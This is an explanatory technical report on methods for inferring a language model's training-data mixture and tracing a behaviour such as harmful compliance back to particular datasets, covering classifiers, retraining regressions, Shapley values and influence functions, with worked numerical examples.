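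### Fingerprints in a model's writing

A model's outputs are more direct evidence of what it learned from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, found recognisable differences even between C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which were all selected from Common Crawl with similar filters. A small language model trained to tell the three apart was correct 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose between, the classifier reached about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Formatting explains part of the difference, since the classifier's accuracy fell to 72% on text without it. The datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

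These fingerprints carry over into the text a model generates. Mansour and Heckel generated thousands of passages from three models, each pretrained on a different web dataset. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the passages to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% for real text from those datasets.

The same approach gives a rough estimate of shares. The researchers used two models trained on known mixtures, one with four sources and the other with seven. They prompted each model with a single random token, collected 2,048 passages and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. Most estimates were close, but the classifier assigned some text to C4 that should have counted as Common Crawl.

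They also applied the seven-source classifier to the model with only four sources. It assigned almost nothing to two of the three extra candidates, scientific papers from arXiv and questions and answers from Stack Exchange, but it again misclassified some Common Crawl text as C4, the third. Including extra candidates therefore seems fairly harmless as long as they are distinctive.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

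Counting the classifier's answers gives biased shares if it regularly confuses one domain with another. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, measure this confusion first and then correct for it:

1. Choose a list of domains and train a classifier on documents from each. The standard setting uses 5,000 documents per domain from public datasets.
2. Run the classifier on other documents whose domains are known. Record the results in a *confusion matrix*, $C$, in which $C_{ij}$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to domain $j$ when the text really comes from domain $i$.
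3. Have the model write many passages in response to neutral prompts, which are meant not to favour any subject or style. Average the classifier's probabilities over all the passages to get a list of observed averages, $\bar{p}$.
4. Find the shares, $\pi$, that best reproduce those averages. They must not be negative and must add up to 1:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \left\| C^{\top}\pi - \bar{p} \right\|^2$$

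Suppose there are two domains, web text and code. On real web text, the classifier gives an average probability of 0.9 to web and 0.1 to code. On real code, it gives 0.3 to web and 0.7 to code. If the model's passages are half web text and half code, the average for web will be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the uncorrected estimate is 60% web and 40% code.

To correct it, let $\pi$ be the true share of web text. The observed average must satisfy

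$$0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.6,$$

which gives $\pi = 0.5$, the true share.

The correction also magnifies errors. In this example, a 3-percentage-point error in the observed average becomes a 5-point error in the share. If the classifier could barely tell the domains apart, with rows of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), a 1-point error would become a 25-point error. Something similar happened when Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate domains: accuracy on LLaMA-7B fell from 95.1% to 42.4%. They merged the two domains for their main tests.

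### How accurate are the estimates?

The accuracy figures are *overlap accuracy*, the proportion of the mixture that the estimate places in the right domain. This is calculated as 1 minus half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares. The table compares the method with two alternatives. One adapts *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, to count how many sample texts from each domain appear to have been in that data. The other is a guess that the entire mixture came from its largest domain.

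| Model | Domains | LLMSurgeon | Best membership-inference result | All in the largest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6 | 95.1% | 40.1% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Amber | 6 | 78.9% | 41.6% | 68.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 66.0% | 52.9% | 34.1% |
| StarCoder | 87 | 30.4% | 27.5% | 13.0% |

The scores for the first two models look less impressive when compared with the last column. Web text makes up about 81% of both mixtures, so someone who knew only that it was the largest domain could score about 81% without examining the model, by guessing that the mixture was all web text. The membership-inference results are a weak baseline because several of the methods did no better on OLMo-1B than guessing equal shares for all six domains, which would score about 36%.

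Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier. The correction raises OLMo-1B's score from 92.8% to 94.5% and StarCoder's from 26.5% to 30.4%.

An estimate of the mixture can be accurate overall but very wrong about small sources. This matters to an auditor because a harmful dataset may be a small part of the mixture. Stack Exchange made up 2.9% of OLMo-1B's data but was estimated at 0.08%, while Wikipedia made up 0.1% and was estimated at 2.04%. An auditor relying on these estimates would wrongly conclude that the model was trained on far more data from Wikipedia than from Stack Exchange.

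With 87 programming languages, even the large shares are unreliable. Java made up 13% of StarCoder's training data but the estimate was zero, and Python made up 9% but the estimate was 27%. Many programming languages look alike, so the calculation has the same difficulty as with C4 and Common Crawl.

Luo and colleagues also fixed all their settings on earlier OLMo models before trying the method on Olmo 3. It scored 86.4%, and its estimate for web text was within 2 percentage points of the true share, but it put books at 3.4% instead of 12.6%.

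In another experiment, closer to a safety audit, they trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a mixture of seven domains in which they had replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset for testing toxicity. With toxic text included as an eighth domain, the method estimated its share at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. These estimates were in the right order and within 3 percentage points of the true shares. But they report no estimate for a model trained without the toxic data, so it is hard to know whether an estimate of 3% would be cause for concern. They recommend using the method to decide which models to examine more closely.

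All these results depend on the prompts. The method estimates how often each domain appears in the model's writing, and the auditor has to assume that these proportions match the training data. Prompts that asked for expository writing cut the score for OLMo-1B from 94.5% to 22.7%. For Amber, the score was 92.4% with conversational prompts and 78.9% with neutral ones. The researchers could compare prompts this way because they knew the true mixtures, which an auditor would not know.

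Chat models are also difficult to analyse because later training changes what they write. Mansour and Heckel point out that a chat model given a random token tends to offer help instead of producing a random passage, so they compared several chat models' answers to the same questions. On one set of questions, their small classifier could hardly distinguish DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's. Its error rate was 48.7%, though a much stronger classifier reduced this to 30%. They suggest that GPT-4o's answers to those questions may have been in DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. That is a reasonable lead, but similar answers could have other causes, and the comparison doesn't show what share of the data came from GPT-4o.

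In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues conclude that methods for inferring mixtures are still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use. LLMSurgeon's results fit this conclusion, since it can usefully estimate the main sources in the training data of a base model (one that has had no chat training) but cannot reliably separate similar sources or measure small ones.

### When a source is missing from the list

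Suppose the auditor uses the same classifier for web text and code, but the real mixture is 40% web text, 40% code and 20% transcripts of phone calls. The auditor doesn't know about the transcripts, and the classifier treats them exactly like web text. The observed average for web is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Solving $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.66$ gives $\pi = 0.6$, so the auditor reports 60% web text and 40% code. This estimate counts the transcripts as web text, so if they caused the behaviour, the auditor will look for the cause in the wrong dataset.

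The mistake can't be detected from the calculation, because shares of 60% and 40% reproduce the observed averages perfectly. In forensic DNA analysis, a similar mistake is often detectable. When Costa and colleagues assumed too few people, STRmix usually failed to produce a usable ratio, because two people can't account for five alleles at one location.

Forensic scientists can also allow for an unknown person, because they know roughly how common each genotype is. An auditor could add an "other" category to the list of domains, but would then need examples of it to train the classifier and fill in that category's row of the confusion matrix. Using unrelated text as examples might help detect some missing sources, but there is no reason to expect a missing source to resemble that text.

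A complete list of datasets can still be ambiguous if the datasets overlap. Mansour and Heckel imagine two datasets that contain the same two kinds of text, A and B, in different proportions. A classifier will tend to assign every passage of type A to the dataset with more of it, even when the passage came from the other one.

### Reading shares from the weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture used in fine-tuning by comparing a model's weights before and after. It also needs labelled examples from every candidate domain, so this method too depends on a complete list of candidate domains.

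The basic idea is that training on a domain pushes the weights in a characteristic direction. If a domain had a large share, its examples should tend to push the original model towards the fine-tuned one. The researchers don't have the intermediate versions of the model, so they create substitutes by blending the two sets of weights in 15 different proportions. For each blended model, they calculate the *gradient* on each example, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example. They then measure how far a training step on the example would move the blended model towards the fine-tuned one:

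$$m = \frac{\langle -g,\; \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{blend}} \rangle}{\left\| \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{blend}} \right\|}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, each $\theta$ is a set of weights, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The researchers rescale these scores and then average them within each domain, which gives one number per domain for each of the 15 blends.

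The auditor can turn these numbers into shares with a fixed formula that gives larger shares to domains with higher averages. Alternatively, the auditor can fine-tune many copies of the original model on known mixtures and train a small neural network to predict the mixture from the scores.

Huang and colleagues tested both on two small, older language models, BERT and GPT-2, using 40 random mixtures from each of four datasets. The table shows the average error in each domain's share, in percentage points.

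| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, best version | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| Fixed formula, best version | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| Membership inference | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Random guess | 20.4 | 20.4 |

The trained network was the most accurate method for both models, but an error of 10 points is large when there are only three to ten domains. The fixed formula did worse than membership inference on BERT, although the researchers describe it as beating every baseline. The trained network did better with blended weights than with real intermediate versions of the models. The researchers think this is because the blends are smoother, since real training includes a lot of random movement.

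These tests were easier than a real audit. The "domains" were categories within one dataset, such as the different ratings of Yelp reviews, and each model had only one round of fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. The auditor in the opening example has several separately compiled datasets and a far larger model, and Huang and colleagues leave large models and multi-stage training to future work. To use the trained network, the auditor would also have to fine-tune dozens of copies of the model, and it may then be simpler to vary the datasets and measure the behaviour directly.

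### Testing one known dataset

An auditor may want to know how much of a particular dataset the developer used. *Dataset usage inference* estimates this without needing a list of the other sources.

The method starts from membership inference. Models usually fit texts or images from their training data slightly better than similar ones they have not seen. The difference is often too weak to say much about a single example, but it can become clear across a whole dataset. If some of the dataset was in the training data and the rest was not, its scores will be a mixture of two distributions:

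$$p_{\text{dataset}}(s) = \pi\, p_{\text{used}}(s) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{unused}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the membership score and $\pi$ is the fraction of the dataset that the developer used. Estimating $\pi$ requires knowing roughly how unused examples score. DUCI, an earlier method by Tong and colleagues, relied on similar data known to be unused and on *shadow models*, which are imitations of the target model trained for comparison. For one image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, training a single shadow model would take more than 1,500 hours on a high-end processor.

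*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with artificial examples. The researchers use a different kind of image generator to make altered versions of the suspect images, and treat these as unused. Generated images contain small technical flaws that could give them away, so they pass the suspect images through part of this generator to give them similar flaws. The process took about 43 minutes for 1,000 images, and the estimated fraction was off by 5.8 percentage points on average for that same 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

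The experiments covered only image generators, and an equivalent for text would need paraphrases that differ from the originals only in being absent from the training data. The experiments also left out the case where the developer used none of the dataset, which the paper treats as a separate question for other methods. An auditor should therefore first establish that the developer used some of the dataset.

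The fraction of a dataset that a developer used differs from the dataset's share of the training mixture. If a developer used 60% of a publisher's 10-million-token archive, those 6 million tokens would make up 6% of a 100-million-token fine-tuning mixture, but about 0.0001% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. Converting one figure into the other requires the size of the whole mixture and the number of times the developer repeated the data.

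Knowing a dataset's exact share of the mixture would not show how the dataset changed the model's behaviour. That requires training a model on a changed mixture and measuring the behaviour again, or reliably predicting the result.

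## What does retraining with different mixtures reveal?

Retraining on a different mixture is the most direct way to measure a source's effect because it captures everything the source does, including its interactions with other sources, and requires no theory of how training works. Each run takes a lot of compute, so researchers have to choose a few mixtures that reveal as much as possible.

| Design | Runs for 7 sources | Runs for 24 sources | What it measures |
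|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one source at a time | 8 | 25 | The effect of removing each source from the full mixture |
| Train on every combination | 127 | 16,777,215 | Every effect and every interaction |
| Train on a sample of combinations and fit a regression | At least 8 | At least 25 | Each source's average effect across the sampled mixtures |

These figures allow one run per mixture. Repeating runs with different seeds multiplies them.

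### Leaving out one source at a time

Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, used the leave-one-out design to study pretraining data for models with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained one model on all the data and others that each left out one of seven datasets, because they considered training on every combination too expensive. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on selected passages of code, mathematics and general knowledge.

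Many effects of leaving out a dataset were not obvious from its name. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) hurt performance most in all three areas. Leaving out StarCoder (computer code) made the model worse at mathematics as well as code. StarCoder helped with mathematics more than OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) helped with code.

The researchers sampled equally from every dataset because FineWeb-Edu is so large that it would otherwise have dominated the mixture. Their results therefore compare equal amounts of each source. An auditor who wants to explain an existing model would have to keep the proportions its developer used.

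Developers also use this design for later stages of training. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes leaving out each of seven fine-tuning datasets in turn. Removing Tulu 3 or Nemotron Science hurt the model most, and the developers adjusted their mixture accordingly.

Leave-one-out experiments miss the effect of any source that has a substitute in the mixture. They also make poor use of each run, since a model trained without StarCoder provides almost no information about the effect of Wikipedia.

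### Estimating all the effects together

A *datamodel* is a regression that predicts a trained model's results from the data that went into it. Applied to whole sources, the simplest version is

$$y(M) = \mu + \sum_S \beta_S z_S + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y(M)$ is the behaviour after training on the set of sources $M$, and $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is the estimated change in the behaviour from adding $S$ to a mixture, $\mu$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain, including chance.

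Varying all the sources at once lets every run help estimate every source's effect. Suppose an auditor can do 24 runs to study seven sources, the sources' effects simply add together, and chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A leave-one-out experiment could train three times on each of its eight mixtures, which gives each estimated effect a standard error of about 1.6 points. If each source instead appears in half of the 24 mixtures, in a balanced pattern, each estimate compares the average of 12 runs with the average of the other 12, and the standard error falls to about 0.8 points.

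This precision depends on the assumption that the datasets' effects are additive. In the earlier example, harmful compliance goes from 2% to 20%. Fitting the regression to all four combinations of the two datasets gives each a coefficient of 9 points, the same as its Shapley value, whether either dataset alone is enough or both are necessary.

The auditor can distinguish the two cases by adding an interaction term, $\delta z_A z_B$, which applies only when both datasets are present. If either dataset alone is enough, the coefficients are 18 for A, 18 for B and −18 for the pair. If both are necessary, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 18. But seven sources form 21 pairs, so a regression that includes every pair needs many more runs.

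### An experiment with 751 training runs

*A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for fine-tuning. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to turn passages from 110 scientific papers on the control of movement into eight types of exercise. These included definitions, multiple-choice questions, explanations of causes, critiques of methods and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. Each type served as a source. Because all eight came from the same papers, the sources differed mainly in the task the model had to do.

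The study includes 751 fine-tuning runs on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Every run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the sources in the mixture. The researchers then tested the model on a type of exercise that the mixture did not contain, so any change in accuracy came from the other types.

The effect of one exercise type on another often differed from the reverse effect. On the largest Qwen3 model, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, while replacing an average source with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. On this model, the two effects clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs of exercise types, and they had clearly opposite signs in three.

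These results count against identifying a responsible dataset by its resemblance to the behaviour, because resemblance doesn't show whether the dataset strengthens or weakens that behaviour. The researchers tested this by choosing mixtures of the sources most similar to each test. In four of the eight cases where the regression results favoured dropping a source, the chosen mixture included the source that lowered accuracy on that test the most.

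Large effects can also cancel out. The largest Qwen3 model answered 20% of multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning and 22% after training on all seven other types. When the researchers dropped three of those types, including the critiques, accuracy rose to 34%. An auditor who saw only the first two figures might wrongly conclude that none of the sources mattered much. A harmful dataset could similarly go unnoticed while another dataset counteracts it, then become a problem when a developer removes the other one.

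Siboni and Rostami also measured how much of the variation in accuracy different regressions could predict on mixtures left out of the fit. The table includes a smaller experiment on 951 abstracts about cancer treatment.

| Information in the regression | Qwen3-32B, movement papers | Mistral-24B, movement papers | Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many sources | 11% | 0.3% | 15% |
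| Which sources | 77% | 75% | 56% |
| Which sources, plus all 21 pairs | 84% | 85% | 52% |

Knowing which sources were present helped prediction far more than knowing how many there were. Adding terms for interactions between pairs of sources improved the predictions for the movement papers, so the sources' effects were not purely additive. The same terms made the predictions slightly worse for the cancer abstracts, where the test had only a tenth as many questions.

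Predicting the results of runs that nobody has done yet is a stricter check on the regression. The researchers used the regression to choose a mixture for each test and recorded the predicted gain over training on all seven sources. In the eight cases where they expected a difference, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. Two small predicted gains turned out to be slight losses, which could be due to chance.

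The scoring is a weakness because an answer's format could affect its score. A program counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to one written by GPT-5-mini, and the mixtures changed the format of the answers as well as their content. In one comparison, 94% of the answers from the model trained on all the sources had more than one sentence, while only 0.2% of those from the model trained on the selected mixture did. When the researchers counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

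The regression also ignores the order of training. In a separate experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on critiques and then definitions scored 9.6 points higher on multi-hop accuracy than one trained on the same examples in the opposite order. A rule derived from the regression correctly predicted the effect of order for only one of five pairs of sources.

### Do the effects carry over to other models and data?

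The estimated effects were similar across models. The effects at each of the four smaller sizes had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.92 with those for the largest Qwen3 model, and the critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every size. The correlation between the largest Qwen3 model and the Mistral model was 0.88. The effects differed more between the movement papers and the cancer abstracts, with a correlation of 0.55 for Qwen3 and 0.28 when the model also changed. The smaller test may account for some of that gap.

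Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, allow for such differences by letting a source's coefficient depend on the data available. They fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model 512 times on different mixtures of five parts of the Tulu 3 dataset, one of which covers safety and when to refuse. For each run they also recorded features of the pool they sampled from, such as its difficulty and writing style, then estimated how the benefit of increasing each part's share varied with those features.

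An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that one dataset's measured effect will hold for a new version of it or for another dataset of the same kind. BeaverTails and Aegis, for example, are both safety datasets, but they had opposite effects.

### What removing a source means when the budget is fixed

In Siboni and Rostami's experiment, the mixture has 1,000 examples from each of six sources. When they remove one source, the other five increase to 1,200 examples each, so the measured effect combines the loss of one source with an increase in the others.

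Keeping the total number of examples fixed when a dataset is left out can make an irrelevant dataset look protective. Suppose a mixture contains six datasets of 1,000 examples each. Every 1,000 examples of dataset B add 2 percentage points to harmful compliance, and the other five datasets have no effect. With all six, B adds 2 points. If the auditor leaves out dataset A and enlarges the other five equally to keep the total at 6,000, B supplies 1,200 examples and adds 2.4 points. The leave-one-out effect of A is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 points, so A appears to reduce harmful compliance, but only because including it reduces the number of examples from B.

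The auditor could train on 5,000 examples instead, which keeps the amount of B constant but shortens training. The right choice depends on whether the developer plans to replace the removed data with more of the remaining data or to train on fewer examples.

Siboni and Rostami prove a related limit, which is that no such regression can separate the effects of particular sources from a general effect of having more sources. The general effect could be modelled by adding a term $\gamma d$, where $d$ is the number of sources in the mixture. But $d$ is the sum of all the $z_S$, so if every $\beta_S$ goes up by some constant $c$ and $\gamma$ goes down by $c$, the prediction gains and loses $cd$ and stays the same.

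For example, three sources might have effects of 3, 1 and −1 points, with no effect from the number of sources. Or they might have effects of 2, 0 and −2 points, with a bonus of 1 point for each source in the mixture. Both descriptions predict 4 points for the first two sources together and 3 points for all three, and they agree for every other combination, so no number of runs could distinguish them. Yet the second source's own effect is 1 point in the first description and zero in the second.

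The runs can establish only the total effect of adding a source at a fixed budget and the difference between one source's effect and another's. This is why Siboni and Rostami report most effects relative to an average source. If every dataset in a mixture reduces harmful compliance, the one that reduces it least will have a positive coefficient relative to the average, and an auditor who removes it without replacing it could still make the model worse.

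### Choosing mixtures that reveal the effects

Pretraining mixtures often contain dozens of sources, and researchers usually vary each source's share instead of leaving sources out. They train many small models on randomly chosen shares, then use a regression to predict the best mixture for a large model. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that the usual way of choosing the shares can make the sources' effects very hard to estimate.

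The usual method draws shares at random around the natural recipe, in which each source's share matches its size. Suppose there are two sources, and accuracy rises steadily by 10 points as source A's share goes from 0% to 100%. If half the runs use 45% of A and half use 55%, the expected difference between the groups is only 1 point, which chance could easily hide. If the two groups use 0% and 100% instead, the expected difference is 10 points. Estimating the effect equally precisely from the narrow range would take 100 times as many runs.

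Experiments can't always vary a source's share from 0% to 100%, because a small source would run out and the model would see the same text repeatedly. Researchers therefore cap each source's share. In their main experiments, Baniecki and colleagues set the caps at about six times the source's natural share. They put the sources in random order, give each one its maximum share until the mixture is full, and leave out the rest. The next run uses the reverse order. With four sources each capped at 50%, one run might be half C and half A, and the next half B and half D.

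They tested this on web pages sorted into 24 topics, and then into 288 narrower categories that each combine a topic with a format, such as academic writing or news. For each sampling method, they trained 512 models of 30 million parameters on the 24 topics and 1,024 models of 60 million parameters on the 288 categories.

With 24 sources, both methods predicted mixture rankings well. With 288, the usual method's widely spread mixtures nearly always broke a cap, so the researchers had to keep them close to the natural recipe. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, then varied only a fifth as much as with the extreme mixtures. Even with all 1,024 models, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was at most 0.39, and more complicated regressions didn't help. The extreme mixtures gave better predictions with half as many models, and a simple linear regression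 did as well as the best alternative.

The researchers then trained models with about a billion parameters on the recommended mixtures. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Sources and test | Natural recipe | Best earlier method | LinMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 sources, ARC | 43.7% | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| 24 sources, HellaSwag | 54.3% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
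| 288 sources, ARC | 43.6% | 44.9% | 51.1% |
| 288 sources, HellaSwag | 54.1% | 55.0% | 61.5% |

Each large model was trained only once, so the small advantages with 24 sources could be due to chance. The HellaSwag result for 24 sources also comes from a version that assumes diminishing returns from each source. The plain linear version put too much weight on four topics and scored 54.3%, no better than the natural recipe.

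These scores show that the method finds good mixtures, which is easier than measuring every source's effect correctly. A mixture can do well even if many of the 288 coefficients are wrong, as long as the most important ones are roughly right. But an auditor who wants to blame one source needs an accurate estimate for that source.

Extreme mixtures make an effect easier to detect, but they differ from the mixture the developer used. If sources interact strongly, a source's average effect across extreme mixtures may differ from its effect in the developer's mixture. A sensible compromise for auditors would be to use extreme mixtures to identify sources that may cause the behaviour, then retrain on the original mixture without those sources.

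### Computing Shapley values for sources

If the effects of sources add up, a source's leave-one-out effect, regression coefficient and Shapley value are equal. If the effects don't add up, Baniecki and colleagues note that fitting the additive regression to every possible combination of sources gives *Banzhaf values*. A source's Banzhaf value is its average effect over every combination of the other sources, while its Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the sources could be added. With only two sources, Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical.

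Exact Shapley values still require a result for every combination of sources. For preference tuning, Tamine and colleagues found a way to approximate these results after training on each source once. They used nine sources from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, so they needed nine training runs instead of 511.

Their method relies on a property of several common preference-tuning methods. In theory, training on a source changes the log-probability of one answer relative to another by a fixed amount, whatever training came before. The researchers can therefore add up the changes from separate models:

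$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) \approx \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before preference tuning, $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$ alone, and $\pi_S$ is the model trained on all the sources in $S$. The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every answer $y$ to a given prompt $x$, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. For each combination of sources, the researchers find the highest-scoring answer from a fixed list and have a separate model rate it. That rating is $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula.

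Even when a method adds up log-probabilities, the datasets' effects on behaviour may not add up. Suppose a model's score for complying with a harmful request is 1.5 below its score for refusing, and datasets A and B each raise the score for complying by 1. Refusal stays ahead with either dataset alone, but compliance leads by 0.5 with both, so both are necessary. If the original gap were 0.5, either dataset would be enough. The method can represent both patterns, but not a case in which training on A changes what the model learns from B.

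The theory assumes that each round of training reaches a perfect optimum, which real training doesn't. Tamine and colleagues checked the approximation on four families of small models, with combinations of three, six and nine sources. The error was never more than twice the typical difference between two runs with different seeds. However, they trained on the sources one after another, and developers often shuffle them together. The method also ranks only existing answers, so it can't show what a model trained on a given combination would write.

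For pretraining, *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats ten languages as sources and measures how much each one reduces the loss on the others. Exact values would take 1,023 pretraining runs, so the paper approximates them from a single run. For six languages, the values for models of 50 million and 243 million parameters had a correlation of 0.99, even excluding each language's effect on itself.

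### From accuracy to harmful behaviour

Most of these studies measure loss or accuracy, not dispositions such as sycophancy or willingness to help with dangerous requests. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), however, reports that fine-tuning three models on ordinary instructions hardly affected their safety, while fine-tuning on a dataset with 250 harmful examples among 5,000 severely weakened it. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes retraining models after removing the 30 examples that various methods rated as most unsafe, and measuring their safety again. Both experiments involve openly unsafe examples. An auditor with four harmless-looking datasets has a harder problem. Nobody has yet shown that a regression over sources predicts harmful compliance as well as it predicts multi-hop accuracy.

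An additive regression might fit refusal behaviour badly, because a model may refuse nearly every harmful request until several sources together push it past a threshold. In that case, most of the sampled mixtures would show no change in refusals.

Small stand-in models may not have the behaviour being studied. A model with 30 million parameters can show which web pages lower the loss, but it can't hold a conversation well enough to have a meaningful refusal rate. Even at 0.6 billion parameters, 18 of Siboni and Rostami's 24 runs failed an automatic check for defective answers, mostly because the model kept writing when it should have filled in a blank. The close agreement between model sizes in these studies is encouraging for loss and accuracy, but doesn't establish that small models acquire harmful tendencies from the same sources as large ones.

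For fine-tuning, an auditor inside the company may be able to avoid stand-ins. Siboni and Rostami estimate that 24 runs on their 32-billion-parameter model take about 22 processor-hours, and in their tests 24 runs were nearly as useful for choosing a mixture as the full set of runs. But each run trained only a small set of added weights on only 6,000 examples. The later stages of Olmo 3's training took about nine days on 1,024 processors, so repeating them in full 24 times would take about seven months on the same machines.

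An outside auditor can rarely do any of this, because it requires the training data, the model as it was before the stage in question, and the developer's training recipe. The auditor could ask the developer to do the runs, but would have to trust the developer to use the agreed mixtures and report every result.

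## Can influence functions estimate a dataset's effect without retraining?

An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if some of its training data counted for slightly more or less. The calculation needs the finished model and the data but no new training runs, so it could in principle replace the hundreds of runs in some retraining experiments. Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate, and researchers began applying them to neural networks in 2017.

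### From one example to a change in behaviour

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard derivation. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on training example $z$. The derivation assumes that training on $n$ examples finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss.

1. Change the importance of one example, $z$, by a small amount $\epsilon$. The best weights become

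$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta).$$

Each example starts with an importance of $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely.

2. At a minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i, \theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, starting from $\epsilon = 0$, to find how fast the best weights move:

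$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. A small push from one example moves the weights much farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

4. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour, $\phi$, which shows how the behaviour responds to each weight, and set $\epsilon = -1/n$:

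$$\phi(\theta_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla \phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

The result is the predicted change in the behaviour if the developer removed the example and retrained. The leave-one-out effect is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

Influence functions need a measure of the behaviour that varies smoothly with the model's weights, which a count of harmful answers doesn't. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution borrowed from reinforcement learning. The auditor samples several answers to each prompt, has another model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and uses those scores to weight the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities.

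Neural networks also violate the derivation's assumptions. Their loss has no single minimum, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, so that they can invert it. For this reason, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, interpret a score as the trained model's response to giving an example more importance, rather than as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it. The assumptions fit especially badly when an auditor traces a chat model's behaviour to its pretraining data, because later training stages have moved the weights away from where pretraining left them.

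### Adding up the scores for a source

The auditor estimates the effect of a whole source by adding up the scores of its examples. Adding up the gradients first, then doing the rest of the calculation once per source, gives the same result with less computation. *TiKMiX* (2025) applies a version of this, called Group Influence, to whole domains of pretraining data.

The sum can be badly wrong even in a simple case. Suppose the model is a single number, $\theta$, and the loss on each data point $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Training then sets $\theta$ to the mean of the data. The gradient is $\theta - z$ and the Hessian is 1.

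Source A has share $s$ and mean $a$, and the rest of the data has mean $b$. The trained model is the overall mean, $m = sa + (1-s)b$. Retraining without A moves it to $b$, so the true change is

$$b - m = s(b - a).$$

The summed influence of A's examples is

$$s(m - a) = s(1-s)(b - a).$$

The estimate is therefore $1 - s$ times the actual effect, which is too small. The table gives the results when A has a mean of 0 and the rest of the data has a mean of 20.

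| A's share | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 18 | 1.8 |

When a source makes up 1% of the data, the estimate is 1% too small, but at 50% it is half the true value. A source with 90% of the data gets the same estimate as one with 10%, although removing the larger source would have nine times the effect. Influence functions are therefore least reliable for the largest sources.

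The error arises because the formula measures the effect of a very small reduction in A's importance and applies the same effect to every further reduction. Each further reduction actually moves the mean more than the one before, because the total amount of data shrinks along with A.

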